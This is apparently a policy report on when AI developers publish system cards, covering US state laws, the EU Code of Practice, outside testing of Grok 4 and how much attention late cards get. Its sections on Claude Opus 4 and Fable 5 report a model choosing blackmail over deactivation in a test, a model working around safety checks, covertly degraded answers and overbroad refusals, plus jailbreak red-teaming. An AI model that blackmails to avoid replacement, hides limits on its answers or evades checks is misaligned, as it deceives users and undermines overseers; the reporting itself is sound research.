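
Muse Spark, with its 20-day gap, is a useful test case. SB 53 would apply only if Meta used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. Even then, Meta could argue that its launch-day materials already included the required summaries. The counterargument would be that the launch post left out the model's likely pre-safeguard rating of "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. The law does not specify how complete a summary must be.

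SB 53 also does not require any particular test. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of a late draft of the bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes a "very light-touch approach" in which developers explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Google's framework allowed it to rely on tests of Gemini 2.0 when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under such a framework, a company could publish a transparency report on time with no new results on dangerous capabilities.

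The duty to give a model's release date should at least make delays easier to measure. The April 2026 card for Grok 4.20 does not give the model's release date. If the law covers that model, the card alone would not be a complete transparency report, though xAI may have published the date elsewhere. Developers do not have to state when they published the report or ran the tests, so outsiders still need other evidence for those dates.

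#### What counts as deployment

Under this law, a company "deploys" a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A third party can be anyone outside the company, including a paying customer. The only exception is access whose primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

This definition doesn't require the model to be finished, so a preview, a beta version and a product for subscribers on a $200 plan can all count as deployment. If the law had applied to deep research in February 2025, OpenAI could not have waited for the launch on the cheaper plan before publishing.

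A company might still try to use the exception by calling a public preview "experimental", collecting feedback from users and claiming that the primary purpose was evaluation. AGORA's text of the law has no test for primary purpose. The claim would be plausible for a preview with a few hundred invited testers, but much less so for a model that the company advertises as its best and offers to millions of people for their ordinary work. Collecting feedback would be weak evidence that evaluation was the primary purpose, since nearly every company learns something from its customers.

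SB 53's definition of deployment covers more than public releases. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, but they received it to secure their software, which looks more like use than evaluation. That was probably a deployment under SB 53, provided the model was above the computing threshold.

Use by a company's own staff does not count as deployment, so a company can use a powerful model internally for months before the public reporting deadline. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but these summaries are confidential.

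Updates are harder to classify. A new report is due only when a developer has "substantially modified" a model, and each large developer's framework describes how it decides whether a change qualifies. For example, Meta's Contemplating mode could make Muse Spark more capable without any new training. The company's own criteria initially determine whether such a feature needs its own report.

#### Leaving things out

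A developer may redact its report to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

These rules allow a company to withhold part of a report, but not to postpone all of it. If one biology result is too dangerous to publish, the company can remove it and publish the rest on launch day.

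### New York and Illinois

New York took its deadline from California's law. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The original did not require a transparency report, but the amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, requires one with the same contents and timing as California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has the same definition of "deploy" and the same rules on redactions.

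New York dropped two stronger rules when it amended the RAISE Act. The original law barred large developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required a yearly independent audit. Large developers must now report on a model's catastrophic risks by launch day, but the act no longer forbids the launch if those risks are unreasonable.

Illinois followed with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

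| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report duty starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 or 2028 (sources differ) |
| Report due | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment | Before or at deployment |
| Access that is not deployment | Mainly for development or evaluation | Mainly for development or evaluation | Mainly for research, development or evaluation |
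| Highest penalty for a large developer | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 |

The start date for transparency reporting in Illinois is uncertain because the law takes effect in two stages. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says most provisions take effect on 1 January 2027. *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which the law firm McDermott wrote before the governor signed the bill, gives 1 January 2028 for transparency reporting. The enacted law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, attaches the 2028 date to the duty to have a safety framework. An earlier version of the bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has no separate start date in its clause on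 transparency reports.

If the enacted clause is the same, the basic report is due from 2027. The start date for the risk summaries is less clear, because they cover assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not require until 2028. This may matter little for the largest companies, because California already requires them to publish the same information.

That earlier version of the bill also differs in two ways that affect timing. It excludes access for research from the definition of "deploy", so a company could share a model widely with academics before its report was due. It also requires the yearly auditor to check compliance with the whole section that contains the publication deadline. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. The audit could therefore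 reveal that a report was late, even if nobody noticed at launch.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for developers of general-purpose models. Developers can show that they are meeting these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the rules on reporting, and Meta declined to sign.

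For its most powerful models, a signatory must give the EU's AI Office a Model Report by the time it places the model on the EU market. The deadline also applies to free products, including previews.

Unlike the American laws, the Code allows a short delay. A company may deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim report without delay and the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith. Fifteen business days is about three weeks, close to the gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research and Muse Spark. But under the Code the regulator has the interim report during that time, while Google and OpenAI had published no card during their gaps.

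The public is entitled to much less than the AI Office is. Signatories must publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and as far as, it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models. They can remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would undermine their safeguards. The summary needs only a high-level description of the risk results and the protections in place. It has no deadline, so a company could meet the Code's timetable while its customers waited months for a system card.

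### Who enforces the deadlines?

In California, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty over a late report, and only against a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same deadline for publishing basic facts, but the penalty clause does not mention them. The maximum penalty of $1 million is less than 0.2% of yearly revenue for any company above the $500 million revenue threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection records that lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million and removed a plan for independent audits in response to opposition.

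The penalty depends on how severe the violation is, so a court could treat a three-month delay as worse than a three-day one. But the law does not make each day of delay a new violation. In New York, a large developer can owe $1,000 for each day it is late in filing a required statement about its ownership and contacts, but neither state has a daily charge for a late transparency report.

Only the attorney general enforces the penalties in Illinois, according to Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. Under the New York and Illinois laws, people who relied on a model before its report came out cannot sue the developer for breaking the reporting rules.

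Fines in the EU could be far larger. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act. Missing a date in the voluntary Code does not automatically breach the Act.

An authority also has to find out that a report was late. California does not require developers to send their transparency reports to the state or to record when the reports went online. The attorney general would have to rely on saved web pages, complaints or employees. SB 53 protects staff who handle safety incidents if they report a violation, such as a late report. Cooley notes that New York removed similar protections from its law, although the new office that oversees the RAISE Act can consider further publication requirements. The office could, for example, ask companies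 for the dates of their tests.

It is not clear whether any authority has yet acted on a late report. California has shown that it is willing to investigate a leading developer. Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The announcement describes an investigation into incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI and its models, including one involving Hugging Face. But the department also said that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly, which could include publication deadlines.

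In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Like the other best-known complaints under the law, this one was not about a late card, since OpenAI had published a system card at launch. OpenAI had rated the model High for cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that the company's safety framework required safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level and that OpenAI had not applied them. Under SB 53 a large developer can face a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, even if it publishes every document on time.

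OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the framework required those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity ability with the ability to work on its own over long periods, and that it had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had the second ability. It also acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The dispute was therefore about what OpenAI had promised to do before release, and publishing earlier would not have settled it.

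In September 2026, the Midas Project again complained about missing safeguards or assessments, this time for GPT-6 Astra. A deadline can get a company to publish an account of its testing by launch day, but someone still has to check whether the company did everything its framework required.

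## What do users, businesses and researchers lack while there is no card?

How much people lose while a system card is missing depends on what they have to decide and whether they can get the information another way. A large company can test a model for weeks before using it, but someone who asks the model about a rash can't. People who never use the model may not know there is anything to find out.

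### Ordinary users

People who ask a chatbot about a symptom, a pension or a family quarrel have to decide how far to trust the answer and how much to reveal. A system card can help them judge the answers. It may include scores on healthcare tasks, or it may warn that a new model guesses more often than the last one, as Anthropic's September card does.

Without a card, a user loses little in any one conversation, because an average score doesn't show whether a particular answer is right. A sensible person checks important medical or financial advice elsewhere, with or without a card. A card is more useful for learning about a model's general behavior, such as how readily it guesses.

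An early system card may be little help to someone deciding what to tell a chatbot. In *Letter to Hegseth re Grok in classified systems*, Warren told the head of the US Defense Department that hundreds of thousands of supposedly private Grok conversations had turned up on Google the year before. Users would want to know about that risk, but system cards mostly cover how a model behaves rather than how an app handles conversations, so an early card would probably not have warned them.

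### Businesses

A business has to decide whether to build a model into its products and which protections to add. Willison, who tested Grok 4 in its first week, thought it looked very strong on benchmarks. But he said, "if I'm going to build software on top of it, I need transparency" (The Journal, *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions*). He added that people who buy software don't want surprises.

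A business can run its own trial, which will probably tell it more about its own tasks than a card would. But trials are much worse at finding rare failures. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 works around safety checks at a rate of at most 0.01%. If the rate were 0.01%, a customer who tried the model 500 times would have about a 5% chance of seeing this even once, but it would happen about 100 times in a product that produced a million responses.

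A business can also wait for the card before adopting a new model, and it may lose little by waiting if its current model works well. It loses more if it has promised its own customers the newest model or if its competitors adopt that model immediately.

### Researchers

Outside researchers need to know what a developer tested, on which version and with what settings. Otherwise they can't check the results, and they may spend weeks repeating work the developer has already done.

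Without a card, users, businesses and researchers rarely have another source of test results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected more than 100,000 published results for 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. A researcher whose score differs from the developer's therefore needs the details of both tests to find out why.

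Many published reports also omit details that researchers need to repeat a test. At least one basic setting was missing in 96.5% of cases, and developers' own reports had the largest gaps. Researchers may therefore learn from a card that a test exists and how the model scored, but still be unable to reproduce the test. That information still helps them choose what to test next.

### Governments and people who never use the model

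A government may want to know whether a new model has reached a danger threshold, so that it can warn laboratories, hospitals or power network operators. Some authorities, such as the EU's AI Office and the UK's AI Security Institute, can sometimes find out privately. Governments without such access depend much more on what developers publish.

People who don't use a model but could be harmed by it can protect themselves if they are warned. A hospital's IT staff, for example, might install security updates faster if they knew that a widely available model had become unusually good at hacking.

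Google's cybersecurity warning about Gemini 2.5 Pro came 45 days after the release, but it is unclear how anyone would have used it sooner, since the model was still below the critical level. The same delay would have been much more serious for a model that had crossed that level.

### Who reads system cards?

All of this assumes that people read the cards, and the evidence for that is thin, especially for the long cards that accompany frontier models. According to *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, 2025), model card users are often developers who want to check that their own systems comply with laws, guidelines and standards. That is plausible, but it doesn't show how many people read the cards.

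Government purchasing provides better evidence of demand. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the director of the White House budget office, sets out what US agencies must ask for when they buy a large language model. At a minimum, they must ask for model, system or data cards, the developer's rules on acceptable use, user guides and a way to report faulty outputs. National security systems are exempt, though Vought encourages the agencies that run them to follow the policy where practicable.

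The agencies are supposed to use this material to check that a model is truthful and politically neutral, and an official doing that has no particular reason to read about biological weapons. Many agencies also buy through resellers, which cannot pass on a card the developer has not written. Vought acknowledges that what a reseller can supply depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate.

Hickok (2026) criticised the policy for allowing vendors to evaluate themselves. Developers usually write their own system cards, so an agency that asks for nothing more has to take much of the card on trust. The policy still shows that a very large buyer wants cards before it signs a contract, whether or not its staff read them closely.

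#### What download figures show

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) found that fewer than half of the 74,970 models on Hugging Face in October 2022 had a card, but that the models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Cards may attract users, or the developers of popular models may be more likely to write them.

To separate these explanations, Liang and colleagues wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. They compared downloads in the three weeks before and after with those of 92 similar models they left alone. Average weekly downloads rose by 29% for one batch of 16 models, while the comparison group showed no significant change. For the other 26 models, downloads rose by 2.2%, about the same as the comparison group's 2.4%.

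The researchers suggest that Thanksgiving may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. But they added the cards to the smaller batch only a week later, so its three-week follow-up also included Thanksgiving. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a card attracts users, and it can't show which part of the card users read.

Later studies suggest that safety information is not the main thing that attracts users to a model. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 66,909 models and found that the most popular tenth had longer cards with more code examples and more links to code and research papers. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) counted the terms related to safety and governance in the cards of the 500 most downloaded models. Differences in downloads explained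 less than 1% of the variation in those counts.

These findings are compatible. Software developers may prefer a model with clear instructions and pay little attention to its safety section. (The second study covers only very popular models, so it could miss a difference between those and obscure ones.)

None of this applies easily to a system card from OpenAI or Anthropic. On Hugging Face, the card appears on the model's download page, and in 2022 the average card was only 191 words long. A frontier model's card is a separate file that can run to hundreds of pages, and customers never have to open it. If anything, the public probably reads these longer cards less.

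### Relying on other people to read them

Even if few people read a card, many others can benefit from it without knowing it exists. Journalists may report its main warning, specialists may compare it with earlier cards, and an employer's technology department may use it to decide which chatbot staff can use.

When companies publish less about their models, outside critics have less material for assessing them. *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, published by the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, describes one such assessment. A researcher named Khlaaf uses public information and evaluation results to assess four commercial models bought by the US Defense Department. She argues that they would probably not meet the usual standards for systems that support critical military work.

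Some intermediaries need a card less because they test products themselves. Common Sense Media, which advises families about technology, assessed Grok in 2026 and, according to Lawfare, found "minimal content restrictions" and sexually explicit conversations with teenage users. A parent could act on that assessment without a card from xAI.

Corporate catalogues combine the seller's own safety findings with information from the model's developer, so customers rely on both companies. Microsoft sells access to many companies' models through its Azure cloud service. Its catalogue entry for one xAI model, *Grok 4* (2025), includes Microsoft's safety findings and directs customers to xAI's card for more on the model's evaluations, expected behaviour and safety systems. In *Grok 4.2 Reasoning*, Microsoft's entry for a later model, some fields contain only the words "The provider has not supplied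 this information".

Indirect reliance is therefore a better argument for publishing cards promptly than the idea that ordinary users study them. Its extent is unknown, though, because how many people would have received a warning, and how many would have acted differently, can't be inferred from the number of people using a model.

### What outsiders learned about Grok 4

Grok 4's card came 42 days after the model's release in July 2025, but within two days of the release, outsiders had found one important fault. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked the model about Israel and Palestine, 54 of its 64 citations referred to Elon Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then reproduced the behaviour on several other controversial topics.

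Testers could see this because Grok 4 displayed some of its reasoning and searches. According to The Decoder, they also found that asking whom "one" should support, rather than whom "you" support, produced a more detailed answer from a wider range of sources. Users who read that article could get better answers straight away by rewording their questions.

The cause was harder to establish. Tim Kellogg, an AI specialist at the software company Icertis, told The Journal that the behaviour seemed "baked into the core of Grok". Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the model was treating a question about its own opinion as one about the views of xAI's leaders.

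xAI's explanation was close to Ringer's. As Nolan reported, the company said that the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. Outsiders had found the fault and guessed the likely cause, and xAI had changed the model's instructions, all within eight days of the release. A card might not have done better, since the one that xAI eventually published did not mention the searches.

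#### Tests of safety and character

Less visible risks got less attention. Andrew Maynard, an academic at Arizona State University, writes in *What's Grok 4's "Moral Character"?* (Future of Being Human) that people post benchmark scores within hours of a launch, but that most of these measure performance, not how a model behaves with people. He gave Grok 4 his own test, a long series of questions about an imagined place beyond Earth with four intelligent beings, only one of them human. A new test by one person is weak evidence for deciding whether to use a model.

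Promptfoo's *Grok 4 Security Report* (2025) is broader. Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, gave the model more than 1,600 prompts in July, across 39 categories such as hate speech, self-harm and attempts to override its instructions. The model failed more often than it passed. However, the report gives two pass rates for security and access control, 50% and 77%, without explaining the difference. A business could reasonably conclude from the report that it needs extra protections, but it could not rely on the exact scores.

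xAI's August card, by contrast, put the share of harmful requests answered at 0.00. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the tests differed. But anyone choosing a model in July had only the alarming result, and anyone who read only the card in August had only the reassuring one.

METR also evaluated Grok 4, according to its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025). METR is known for measuring the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete on their own. It warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure models some time after their release and skip some entirely.

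#### Microsoft's evaluation

Microsoft had more resources than most testers and a strong reason to use them, because it planned to sell Grok 4 to businesses. In *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*, Çıtak (2025) summarises reporting by The Verge, a technology news site, that Microsoft's staff attacked the model throughout July to find its weaknesses. One source described some of the early reports as "very ugly". Microsoft usually offered new OpenAI models on the day they came out, but it prepared a private preview of Grok 4 for a small number of customers.

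Microsoft opened Grok 4 to more customers on 29 September, 82 days after xAI released it. Microsoft said in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) that it had spent the previous month working with xAI on safety and that its own content filter would be on by default. It also warned customers that Grok 4 was "not a deploy and forget model" and told them to add their own checks.

In the catalogue entry, Microsoft said more bluntly that it had found Grok 4 "less aligned" than the other models it had evaluated and offered directly through Azure. Grok 4 was more likely to produce harmful content, and it scored lower on tests of safety and of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's protections. Because the content filter might not cover every kind of harm, Microsoft advised customers to run their own evaluations before using the model in a finished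 product.

This finding deserves more weight than most outside test results because Microsoft compared many models and had a commercial reason not to discourage its own customers. It also reached a similar conclusion about a later model, which Microsoft's *Grok 4.3* describes as "less safe" than the others.

But the finding did little for the public during the gap. Microsoft tested the model in July, but its catalogue entry dates from September, after xAI had published the card. Until then, the public had only an anonymous remark in the press. Azure customers benefited because Microsoft held the model back, but anyone who subscribed to Grok through xAI could use it from the first day without knowing what Microsoft's testers had seen.

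#### The US government as a buyer

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US government agencies, also preferred to test models itself. In FedScoop's *Government coders are studying whether major AI models*, GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, describes the agency's tests of Grok 3 and Grok 4 that summer. Staff tried each model first without a system prompt (the standing instructions that shape its answers), then with one, and then with one designed to make it behave badly. A safety board would review the results. Whitman wanted to know how well the models matched what companies had advertised to agencies, but he gave no scores.

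On 25 September the GSA announced that agencies could buy Grok for $0.42 per organisation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* (2025). Five months later Grok was still missing from USAi, a GSA service where federal employees can try different models. The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that this was largely because of safety concerns. By then xAI's card had been out for half a year, but it had not settled the safety question for this buyer.

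### How far outside testing can replace a card

Outside testing is a fairly good substitute for a card when it comes to how a product behaves in ordinary use. Users and journalists discovered Grok's searches for Musk's opinions, and Microsoft compared the model with its rivals in a way few developers would volunteer to do for their own product. On both points, outsiders did better than xAI's card.

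Without a card, users, businesses and researchers are much less able to judge a model's dangerous abilities. Promptfoo's test included requests about weapons of mass destruction, but such tests mainly measure whether a model will answer. Specialists and different tests are needed to find out whether the answer would help someone make a weapon. Nobody relying on the tests published in July could have learned the virology results in xAI's later card.

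Outsiders also normally can't tell whether a model that refuses to help with a pathogen lacks the knowledge or has been blocked by a filter. The difference matters because someone may later find a way around the filter. The GSA could remove the system prompt, but that is only one layer of protection. SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra with its biology classifiers switched off only because OpenAI gave it access to that version.

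A card can include information about the company's release decision that testing the model cannot reveal, such as which results it had on release day, which danger threshold it applied, and why it decided that the remaining risk was acceptable. Only the company, or someone it has allowed to see its records, can supply that information.

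## Does a late card get less attention?

A late card probably gets less attention, although nobody appears to have measured this for system cards. Journalists write most about a model, and enthusiasts test it most, in the days around its launch. A card published at launch reaches them while they are looking for things to say about the model. A card published weeks later may reach fewer people, and many of them will already have formed an opinion of the model or started to rely on it. Researchers have studied similar effects with news stories, company results and corrections.

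### How quickly interest fades

Wu and Huberman (2007), in *Novelty and Collective Attention*, studied Digg, a website where users submitted news stories and voted for the ones they liked. Popular stories moved to the front page. The researchers recorded the votes for 1,110 of these stories every minute and modelled their growth as

N(t) = (1 + r(t)X(t)) × N(t−1)

Here N(t) is the number of votes after t minutes, X(t) is a random growth rate, and r(t) is a "novelty factor" that starts at 1 and falls as the story gets older. The measured r(t) fell roughly as e^(−0.4t^0.4). On that curve, half of a story's proportional growth came in the first 69 minutes, and after three hours votes were growing at less than 3% of their initial proportional rate. *The Hidden Geometry of Attention Diffusion* (2015) found the same kind of curve in a second set of Digg data, with three million votes on 3,553 stories.

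Researchers disagree about why attention declines. Wu and Huberman emphasised fading novelty, but the stories they studied also typically left the front page after one or two hours. Simkin (2012), in *Why does attention to web articles fall with time?*, examined visits to 150 blog entries and news articles over up to three years, and attributes the decline to the link to an article moving down the front page and then disappearing from it. If Simkin is right, a company could win back some attention for a late card by promoting it as prominently as it promoted the model. Promotion would help less if people have lost interest in the model.

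The 69-minute figure doesn't apply to AI launches. The exact rate depends on the medium, as Wu and Huberman note, and people discuss a major model for much longer than an hour. More fundamentally, the Digg studies followed single stories as they aged, whereas a late card is a new document about an older subject, so it gets its own initial period of attention. The studies support only the claim that public interest moves on quickly and that a late card has to compete with newer subjects.

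### News that arrives when people are distracted

Research on company earnings is a closer match because it covers new information that arrives when fewer people are paying attention. DellaVigna and Pollet (2008), in *Investor Inattention and Friday Earnings Announcements*, compared earnings announced on Fridays, when the weekend may distract investors, with those announced on other weekdays. They used 143,583 announcements from 1995 to 2006, 8,166 of them made on a Friday. For each, they calculated how far earnings differed from analysts' forecasts and how much the share price moved immediately and over the following months.

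Compared with announcements on other days, Friday announcements had a 15% smaller immediate response and a 70% larger delayed response. About 60% of the total response to Friday news came late, against 40% for other days. Trading volume around the announcement was also 8% lower on Fridays.

Investors therefore caught up eventually, and they had a financial reason to, since a trading strategy based on the slow reaction to Friday news would have earned about four percentage points a month in abnormal returns. Chatbot users have no comparable reward for going back to look for a safety document. A bank about to build a product on the model does have a reason to look, so late cards may lose a much larger share of their general readers than of their professional ones.

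Companies that announced on Fridays were about 10% smaller than the others, and DellaVigna and Pollet acknowledge that they could not fully control for differences between companies. AI developers that publish late may also differ from those that publish on time. For example, they may be less well known for safety work or write shorter cards.

Launch day can also be a bad time to get attention. DellaVigna and Pollet cite research in which share prices responded more slowly on days when many other companies announced results. Campsie and colleagues describe similar crowding in AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all releasing models in a single week around the start of September 2026. A card published that week competed with three other companies' launches, and might in principle have found more readers a month later.

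### First impressions and later corrections

A late card also reaches people who have already made up their minds. Psychologists have studied a related problem called the continued influence effect, in which people keep using information after learning that it was wrong. In a 1994 experiment, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave participants a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many participants still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even when they remembered the correction. The correction worked better when it came with another explanation for the fire.

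This applies only partly to late cards, because most of them don't retract anything. For example, when Grok 4 launched, Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported Musk's claim that the model was at "post-graduate, Ph.D. level in everything". Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* reported that the most powerful version scored 44.4% with tools on a 2,500-question academic test, compared with 26.9% for the best Google model. The card that xAI published six weeks later didn't contradict those scores. It added safety results, including the 43% score on the lying test.

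Someone who read only the launch coverage would therefore have known too little about Grok 4 but would not have been misinformed. Learning something new is probably easier than correcting a false belief, provided that the person sees the new information. The research on corrections is more relevant to users who took the company's silence as a sign that it had found no serious problems.

### Claude Opus 4

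Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with a system card that described a test in which the model played an assistant at a fictional company. The model could read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. *New AI Model Will Likely Blackmail You* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the model chose blackmail over deactivation 84% of the time.

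At least four outlets reported this the next day: Entrepreneur, in Shibu's article; Axios, in *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025); Semafor, in *Anthropic’s AI resorts to blackmail in simulations* (2025); and Fortune, in Nolan's *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair* (2025). Four days later, Fortune published Goldman's *When an AI model misbehaves, the public deserves to know* (2025), which discussed how companies should explain such findings to the public.

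A story about a machine that blackmails an engineer would have attracted reporters in any week, though the launch may have helped. Anthropic later published more research on the same behaviour, in which it tested 16 models and found the problem in other developers' models too. That research was not part of a model launch, yet Nolan cited it in July in the article about Grok 4's missing card, so a striking enough result can evidently get attention without a launch.

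### Claude Fable 5

The reaction to Claude Fable 5 is better evidence that launch-day attention matters, because people were reacting to a dry paragraph in a 319-page card. Anthropic released the model and the card on 9 June 2026, and wrote in the card that it would limit the model's usefulness for developing frontier language models, for example when someone asked for help designing the chips or software used to train them.

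Fable 5 openly passed risky cybersecurity and biology requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic planned to limit help with AI development by weakening the answers without telling the user. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz's review of the card, quotes the original text. The methods included rewriting the user's prompt and adjusting the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected these limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

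A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, quoted the passage from Anthropic's card 52 minutes after someone had posted a link to the document. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a wider backlash followed within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access "in an under the table fashion". Jeremy Howard, who had tested Grok 4, objected to the limits themselves, arguing that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's.

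#### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic agreed to end the secrecy the day after the launch. A spokesperson apologised and told Fortune, "We made the wrong tradeoff." The company said that requests caught by the limits would now visibly go to Opus 4.8, and that developers using the model's API would get a reason for each refusal.

Anthropic also explained why it had originally hidden the safeguard, in a statement that Willison reproduces. People can probe a visible safeguard to learn what triggers it, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which let Anthropic release the model quickly and block few harmless requests by mistake. The company warned that visible safeguards would block more harmless requests while it improved them.

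Anthropic kept the limits. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, reports that the company defended them partly on national security grounds, saying it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their chips. Howard's objection therefore still applied. Willison welcomed the change but thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals altogether.

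On 11 June Anthropic revised the card to describe the new behaviour and recorded the revision in its change log. Anthropic kept an account of the model's "welfare concerns" about the first version of the limits and labelled it as referring to that version.

Two other disputes over Fable 5 were about different subjects. On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic had to disable both models for all customers (Willison, 2026). Access later returned. Users also complained that the biology safeguards blocked harmless questions. Anthropic cut those blocks by about 85% in August, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

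#### What a later card would have meant

Outsiders would have struggled to discover the hidden limits by testing the model, because they affected only about three requests in 10,000 and a deliberately weakened answer looks much like an ordinary poor one. Anthropic published the card at launch, so the researchers affected could object on the first day. If it had published the card three weeks later, they could have unknowingly paid for worse answers for as much of that time as the model was available.

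However, this case was unusually likely to get a quick response because it affected AI researchers, who are among the most likely readers of a system card. A paragraph about worse answers to hospital patients' questions would have given fewer readers a personal reason to complain.

The correction may not have reached or satisfied everyone, even after one or two days. Mowshowitz thought the matter was mostly solved but expected some critics to stay angry or to doubt that Anthropic had stopped. That is one writer's opinion, though it fits the research on first impressions.

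### The late cards for Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

xAI's card for Grok 4 came out in August 2025 to much less notice. No general news outlet appears to have run a story about it, although a thorough archive search might find one. The clearest response came from a specialist blog, in AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, about two weeks later. Even that post is mainly about the safety framework that xAI published at around the same time. It calls the card disappointing but "much less important".

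The blog's main complaint was about how xAI assessed the risk of losing control of a model. The framework allowed release if the model lied in fewer than half of cases on the same lying test, which AI Lab Watch considered almost irrelevant to catastrophic risk. Grok 4 passed with 43%. A week after publishing the framework, xAI announced a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, whose card gave a rate of 71.9%. According to a later note in the forum version, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, xAI did not directly acknowledge that this broke its rule. It argued that the result was not a serious concern because it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant.

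This was arguably more serious than Anthropic's hidden limits, since a company appeared to have exceeded its own release threshold, but it drew no comparable public reaction. xAI had not replied about a week after the original critique appeared, whereas Anthropic had changed its policy within a day or two. Some of the difference may come from the companies' attitudes to criticism rather than audience size.

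Kahn and Nolan wrote a Fortune story about Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro the day after the card appeared, with a headline that used the words "meager" and "worrisome". Google had published the card on the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, and the article also discussed those models, GPT-4.1, Meta's Llama 4 and a change to OpenAI's safety framework.

That story could not include the dangerous-capability results, which Google did not publish until May. The press covered the first card because it was late and had little detail, rather than because of what Google had found.

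The table shows the news articles mentioned above that are about each card or its contents.

| Model | When the card came out | Articles identified | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Launch day | 4 the next day and 1 later that week | The blackmail test |
| Claude Fable 5 | Launch day | At least 5 in the following days | The hidden limits |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 days after release | 1 the next day | The card's lateness and lack of detail |
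| Grok 4 | 42 days after release | No news articles, 1 specialist critique | xAI's safety framework |

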